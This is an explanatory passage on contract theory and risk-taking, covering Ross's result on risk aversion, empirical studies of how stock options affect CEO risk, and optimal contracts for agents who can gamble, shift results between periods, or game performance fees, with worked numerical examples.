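The gamble raises average pay by half in every row. But with more options, the executive has more money tied to the share price, and with three or more, the executive's dislike of risk outweighs the increase in average pay.

Stephen Ross proved in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004) that no pay schedule makes every expected-utility maximizer more willing to take risks, and that none makes every one of them less willing.

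Let f(x) be the pay for output x, and let A(w) be the agent's absolute risk aversion at wealth w. If the agent has no other wealth, its risk aversion towards output is

A(f(x)) × f′(x) − f″(x)/f′(x)

Here f′ is the extra pay for an extra dollar of output, and f″ is the rate at which f′ rises. Ross compares this with A(x), the agent's risk aversion if it simply owned the output. The two can differ for three reasons:

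- **Convexity.** If f′ rises with output, the agent becomes bolder.
- **Magnification.** If the agent gets more than a dollar for each extra dollar of output, its risks grow and it becomes more cautious. If it gets less than a dollar, it becomes bolder.
- **Translation.** The schedule leaves the agent with wealth f(x) instead of x, and it may be more or less risk-averse there.

The theorem follows from the last of these. If a schedule f pays an amount f(x) different from x at some output x, it makes some possible agents more cautious and others bolder. An agent becomes more cautious if it is almost risk-neutral when its wealth is x and extremely risk-averse when its wealth is f(x), and bolder if the pattern is reversed.

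A schedule makes a particular agent bolder if the expression above is less than A(x) at every output. Under CARA there is no translation effect, so the condition is that f″/f′ exceeds α(f′ − 1). Any convex schedule that pays at most a dollar per extra dollar of output meets this condition.

Under logarithmic utility, even an ordinary option can fail the test. Suppose the share price is $150, well above the strike price of $100. Small price changes then move the option's payoff dollar for dollar, so convexity and magnification have no effect. But the executive has $50 instead of $150, which makes the executive three times as risk-averse as an owner of the share.

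### What happened when executives received more options

Theory doesn't settle whether options make executives take more risk or less, so researchers have looked at what executives do. A simple comparison of companies can mislead, because a board may grant more options when it sees good risky projects ahead. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, avoid this problem by using two features of multi-year pay plans at large American companies between 1992 and 2010.

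Some boards grant options of the same dollar value each year for a cycle of about two years, then start a new cycle, usually at a higher value. Shue and Townsend predicted the start of each cycle from the length of the previous one. If an executive's cycles began in 1990 and 1992, they predicted another in 1994. They then checked whether risk rose in the predicted years. They used predicted rather than actual dates because an executive might renegotiate early for reasons that also affect the company's risk.

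Other boards grant the same number of options each year. A new option is worth more when the share price is higher, so when share prices rise across the industry, these grants become more valuable, while fixed-value grants stay the same. The second design compares how risk changes at the two kinds of company after such a rise. It assumes that they would have responded alike if their option grants had not differed.

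The two designs produce similar estimates even though they rest on different assumptions. For a grant of average size, a 10% increase in new options raises the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%, so volatility of 30% a year would rise to about 31%. Most of the increase came from extra borrowing, which makes shares more volatile even if the business itself doesn't change. The effect on investment was modest and mostly not statistically significant, so the estimate is weak evidence that options lead executives to choose riskier projects.

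Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, had used a different event, a 2005 change in American accounting rules that made options less attractive for companies to grant without changing the incentives an option gives its holder. Companies cut their option grants sharply, but Hayes and her colleagues found little evidence that investment or financing became less risky.

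Shue and Townsend explain why that finding is hard to interpret. Companies that cut options tended to grant more shares, and many of those shares paid out only above a performance threshold, much as options do. The rule also applied to every company at once, which left no comparison group. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, which uses the same accounting change, describes the wider evidence on options and useful risk-taking as mixed.

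The positive estimate is consistent with Ross, who rules out an effect that holds for every agent but not an effect on the average executive. A board that wants more risk may welcome the effect. In a 2014 draft, which Chicago Booth's *Should You Give Your CEO Stock Options?* quotes, Shue and Townsend suggest that moderate increases in options may be an effective way to encourage risk-taking.

### Making gambling worthless

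An agent that can gamble freely will do so wherever its pay rewards gambling. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018) derive the best contract for such an agent in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*. In their model, the agent first works and privately sees an interim result. Before the principal sees the final output, the agent can, at no cost, replace that result with any gamble that has the same average.

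The engineer earns the $100 bonus only if the pump's total value reaches $1,400. If the engineer learns that the pump is heading for $700, a fair gamble between $0 and $1,400 gives an even chance of the bonus, worth $50 on average, instead of nothing. If the pump is heading for $1,050, a fair gamble between the same two values succeeds three times in four and is worth $75.

On a graph, the bonus schedule is flat at zero and jumps to $100 at the target. The highest average pay the engineer can get by gambling rises in a straight line from zero to $100 at the target, then stays flat. This line, called the concave closure, is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the schedule, like a string pulled tight over the graph.

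The manufacturer can therefore do at least as well by paying along that line directly. Each interim result is then worth as much to the engineer as before, so the engineer has the same reason to work but gains nothing by gambling. If the engineer is risk-averse, the manufacturer also saves money. When α is 0.01, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $38 to the engineer, so for an interim result of $700 the manufacturer can pay $38 outright instead of $50 on average.

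A risk-averse agent's utility must be concave in output, but pay itself may be convex. The inverse-utility schedule described earlier makes utility linear in output, so it is as convex as pay can be over its whole range without encouraging free gambles. However, any overestimate of α would make the schedule encourage them.

### Why a straight line can be the best contract

A principal would often like to offer more convex pay than this. Very high output is the strongest evidence of hard work, so when the agent is risk-neutral and its pay has a floor, concentrating pay on the best results is the cheapest way to motivate it. This doesn't work if the agent can gamble freely. Strictly concave pay is no better, because it gives too much for poor results. The principal can replace it with a linear contract that has the same lowest payment and is steep enough to leave the agent equally well off.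 This shifts pay from low output to high output, so the agent works harder. Barron and colleagues show that the best contract in this case is linear.

The line has to start at the worst result the agent could gamble on, and this can be expensive. Suppose that an effort of a produces average output of a dollars and costs the agent a²/2,000, that pay cannot fall below zero, and that the agent has no better alternative. The share needed for that effort is a/1,000. If the worst possible output is a loss of L, average pay is the share times (a + L). The principal's best choice is then:

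| Worst possible loss | Agent's share | Average output | Agent's average pay | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $500 | $250 | $250 |
| $250 | 37.5% | $375 | $234 | $141 |
| $500 | 25% | $250 | $187.50 | $62.50 |
| $1,000 | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under these contracts, the agent never causes the possible loss on purpose, because it gains nothing by gambling. The possibility of that loss still costs the principal money, because the agent must have something left to lose at every outcome down to the worst one. When the worst loss reaches $1,000, the principal stops trying to motivate the agent.

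The same trade-off appears in the failing project, where the agent preferred a gamble on $150 or $20 to a sure $85. If the agent instead earns 10% of everything above $20, the safe course pays it $6.50 and the gamble pays $2.60 on average. The principal now pays $6.50 for a result that earned the agent nothing under the old contract, but avoids a gamble that would have cost the principal about $40 on average.

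If the agent is risk-averse, the limit on convexity may bind for only part of the range of results. In a common case, the best contract makes the agent's utility linear in results below some threshold and strictly concave above it, where the contract balances insurance against incentives in the usual way. The threat of gambling can still change pay above the threshold, because it changes how much incentive that part of the contract has to supply.

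The principal may like risk. Barron and colleagues give the example of shareholders of financial institutions who, before the 2008 crisis, expected a government bailout. A linear contract is still best for such a principal when the agent is risk-neutral. Under this contract, the agent doesn't mind which fair gamble it takes, so it is willing to take the ones the principal prefers. The contract removes the agent's own reason to gamble, but it doesn't protect outsiders from a principal that wants the agent to gamble.

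Suppose gambling also costs the agent $1 for every 10,000 units of variance in output. The principal can then add 0.0001 times the square of output to a linear contract without rewarding gambling. For example, swapping a sure $500 for even odds of $0 or $1,000 raises this extra pay by $25 on average but also costs the agent $25. As gambling gets cheaper, the extra pay has to shrink, and the best contract approaches a linear one.

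### Moving results between periods

An agent that controls when results appear can exploit convex pay without taking any risk. Suppose a salesperson sells 1,200 units a year and earns $2 for each unit above 100 in a month. The salesperson earns nothing by recording 100 units every month, but $1,200 by recording 200 units every other month.

Barron and colleagues show that this problem is mathematically the same as gambling when both sides are risk-neutral and the pay rule stays the same throughout the period. Spending half the months at 200 units and half at zero has the same effect on total pay as an even chance of either. The best contract is again linear, for the same reasons.

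Studies by Oyer in 1998 and Larkin in 2014 found that salespeople with convex incentives bunch their sales. Executives who expect severe penalties for missing the market's expectations do the opposite and smooth their companies' earnings. A linear rule gives no reason to do either, which strengthens Holmström and Milgrom's case for paying the same bonus per sale in every period.

### Performance fees and losses that come later

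Linear pay removes the reward for gambling only if the principal bases it on the final result. Fund managers often collect fees each year, before a rare loss has time to appear. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows how a manager with no skill can exploit this.

Suppose the risk-free interest rate is zero. A manager runs $100 million, charges 20% of each year's gain and returns the other 80% to the investors. A skilled manager earns 10% a year without risk. An unskilled one can produce the same record by betting the fund against a rare event, such as a market crash. The bet brings in $10 million if the event doesn't happen and wipes out the fund if it does. At fair odds, the chance of the event is 1 in 11.

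The smaller the return the unskilled manager imitates, the longer the imitation is likely to last:

| Yearly return imitated | Chance of collapse each year | Chance of a perfect ten-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 82% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 61% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 39% |

Over five years, the manager who imitates a 10% return collects $7.6 million in fees on average. The bets are fair, so this money comes entirely out of the investors' capital. Until the fund collapses, its returns are identical to a skilled manager's, so no statistical test on them can tell the two managers apart.

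Delaying the fees helps only a little. If the investors hold back all five years' fees, $10 million in total, and pay them only if the fund survives, the unskilled manager still has a 62% chance of collecting them. The manager's average pay falls from $7.6 million to $6.2 million.

The investors could also demand a deposit that the manager forfeits in a collapse. If a $10 million fee is due after five years, a deposit of $16.4 million would leave a risk-neutral unskilled manager with nothing to gain. But a skilled manager could have invested that money at 10% a year and made $10 million. The deposit costs the skilled manager as much as the fee brings in, so it drives away skilled and unskilled managers alike.

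Foster and Young prove that this problem is general. If a contract depends only on the history of returns and keeps out risk-neutral managers without skill, it also keeps out risk-neutral managers who can reliably beat the risk-free rate. They conclude that postponed bonuses and repayment clauses won't stop the imitation unless investors can also see what managers hold and how they trade. The argument in the example depends on the skilled manager having a profitable use for the deposit. A manager whose strategy has no room for more money would give up less by making the deposit.

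Skilled managers may gamble too. In *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (2015), Makarov and Plantin study managers who can give up profitable trades for losing ones that make them look more skilled for a while. Their best way to look more skilled is to take hidden risks of rare, large losses. The temptation is stronger for impatient managers and for those whose skill would earn a high profit per unit of risk on a larger fund.

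A linear fee doesn't remove the temptation to gamble, because a good record also attracts new money to manage. Makarov and Plantin propose long-term contracts in which the payment date depends on the manager's cumulative performance, so the delay changes as results come in instead of being fixed in advance.

### Making early pay depend on later stages

In a staged project, holding back pay can also keep the agent from leaving. Suppose testing will cost the engineer between $0 and $20, with every amount equally likely, and the engineer learns the cost only when testing begins. A $10 fee covers the average cost, but an engineer who is free to leave will quit half the time. If the manufacturer is holding $50 of the engineer's earlier pay until testing is over, the engineer will finish even if testing costs $20. The fee then needs to rise by only about 17 cents to cover the risk.

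Later stages can also reveal how skilled the agent is. *Dynamic Contracts with Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Gershkov and Perry, 2012) studies an agent that knows its own skill and faces a series of tasks. The agent learns each task's difficulty when the task arrives, and can accept or refuse it. The principal sees refusals but not effort.

One way to use such a series is to pay for an early success only if every later stage succeeds. The agent's pay then depends on its unbroken run of successes at the end. Compare this with a separate bonus for each success, in a project with five independent stages. A skilled agent succeeds 95% of the time in each stage and a less skilled one 80% of the time, and both have an α of 0.01. The bonuses give the skilled agent the same average pay under both contracts:

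| Contract | Skilled: average pay | Skilled: worth to agent | Less skilled: average pay | Less skilled: worth to agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for each success | $475 | $459 | $400 | $352 |
| $110.51 for each success in the final run | $475 | $258 | $297 | $130 |

The conditional contract widens the gap in average pay from $75 to $178. An unskilled agent is unlikely to get through every remaining stage, so it expects to lose most of its early earnings. This makes the contract good at screening, or getting agents to sort themselves by skill.

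It also raises the skilled agent's risk premium from $16 to $217, because a single failure in the last stage wipes out all its pay. As with pay that arrives only after success, the agent has a fixed chance of getting nothing, here 5%, so no bonus, however large, can make the contract worth more than about $300 to it.

The principal could add a fixed fee of $201 to restore the skilled agent's $459. The less skilled agent would also receive the fee and would value the whole contract at about $331. The gap between what the contract is worth to each agent would then be $128, compared with $107 under separate bonuses. The principal would spend $201 more on a skilled agent to widen the gap by $21.

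The contract also changes which tasks the agent accepts. After four successes the agent has $442 at stake. If the last task has a 60% chance of success and refusing it costs nothing, accepting would bring an average of only $332. Even a risk-neutral agent would therefore refuse, although the principal may have wanted the task done.

*Calibrated Incentive Contracts* (Chassang, 2013) offers a gentler way to make pay depend on later results. It starts from a plain share of all gains and losses, which is unenforceable because the agent has limited liability. The contract instead adjusts the agent's pay and the amount of money the agent manages so that, over time, total pay stays close to what that share would have paid. Its performance guarantees hold whatever process generates the returns, so the principal doesn't need to know the odds.

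Under a running account of this kind, a late loss reduces the agent's pay by an amount that depends on the size of the loss. Suppose an agent with a 10% share makes $1,000 in each of four stages and then loses $500. If the principal settles at the end, the agent gets $350, whereas the contract based on the final run would pay nothing. The account works only if it runs long enough for hidden losses to appear, because an agent that collects its pay and leaves before then still profits.

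### When the agent is too cautious

Contracts that hold back pay or punish failure suit a principal that wants to prevent gambling. The pump manufacturer at first had the opposite problem, because its engineer adapted the existing pump even though a new design was better on average. The new design adds either $1,000 or nothing, never $400. If effort didn't matter, the manufacturer could pay well for either of those results and poorly for $400. But an idle engineer also adds nothing, so paying well for failure would reward idling.

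Chade and Swinkels (2025), in *Initiative*, analyze this conflict. Their agent chooses between a safe project, which needs no effort, and a risky one, whose results depend on effort. The principal sees only the result. In one of their examples there are three possible results. Medium effort costs the agent 1 in utility, its alternative is also worth 1, and the utility of pay w is √(2w). Converted from utility into money, the cheapest contracts that produce medium effort on the risky project are:

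| Result | Chance, safe project | Chance, risky with low effort | Chance, risky with medium effort | Pay if the principal can see the project | Pay if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 3.46 | 0.50 |
| High | 0 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 4.35 | 9.59 |

If the principal used the first contract without being able to see which project the agent chose, the agent would choose the safe one. It would get a utility of 2.63 for certain, compared with 1 from the risky project after the cost of effort. The second contract pays much less for the middle result, more than twice as much for the high result and slightly more for failure. It raises the principal's average cost from 2.63 to 3.42.

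With this utility function, the agent's utility from pay after a result x has a simple form:

v(x) = λ + μ × l(x) − η × s(x)

Here l(x) measures how strongly the result points to hard work, and s(x) is how likely the result is under the safe project relative to the risky one. The multipliers λ, μ and η are set so that the agent accepts the contract, works and avoids the safe project. A low result is evidence against effort but evidence of initiative, and a middle result is often the reverse. A high result is evidence of both, so the agent is paid the most for it.

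Chade and Swinkels prove that the agent earns more for extreme results, and less for middle results, under a condition on how the evidence of effort varies with output. Roughly, s(x) must be strictly concave when output is measured on a scale along which that evidence rises at a steady rate. They suggest this pattern may help explain why chief executives get generous severance packages as well as large rewards for success, and why tenured academics are so well protected against failure.

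The condition doesn't always hold. In one counterexample, the safe project yields only moderately good results, which are signs of hard work. Paying less for them discourages the safe project but also weakens the incentive to work, so the principal compensates by punishing the very worst results more harshly. In another, discouraging the safe project strengthens the incentive to work, so the principal can pay less for the very best results. The popular advice to tolerate failure is therefore wrong in some settings.

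The need for initiative also changes how much effort the principal asks for. Suppose that in the example the low result is worth 0 to the principal and the middle one 1, and that high effort costs the agent 3.6 and always produces the high result. The principal's average profit is then:

| What the agent does | High result worth 9 | High result worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 0.50 | 0.50 |
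| Risky, low effort | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Risky, medium effort, project visible | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Risky, medium effort, project hidden | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| Risky, high effort | −1.58 | 1.42 |

A principal that can see the project asks for medium effort in both columns, but a principal that cannot see it settles for the safe project in the first column and demands high effort in the second. Medium effort becomes expensive in that case because it often leads to the middle result, which the safe project also produces.

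Chade and Swinkels's agent can choose a safer project but cannot add noise to its results, whereas the agent in Barron and colleagues' model can only add noise. An agent that can do both limits how much the principal can reward extreme results. Under the contract for medium effort on a hidden project, if the high result is worth 12, an agent heading for the middle result would keep it, because its utility of 1 exceeds the expected utility of 0.94 from a fair gamble between the low and high results. If the high result is worth only 9, a fair gamble succeeds more often and its expected utility rises to 1.05, so the agent would take it.
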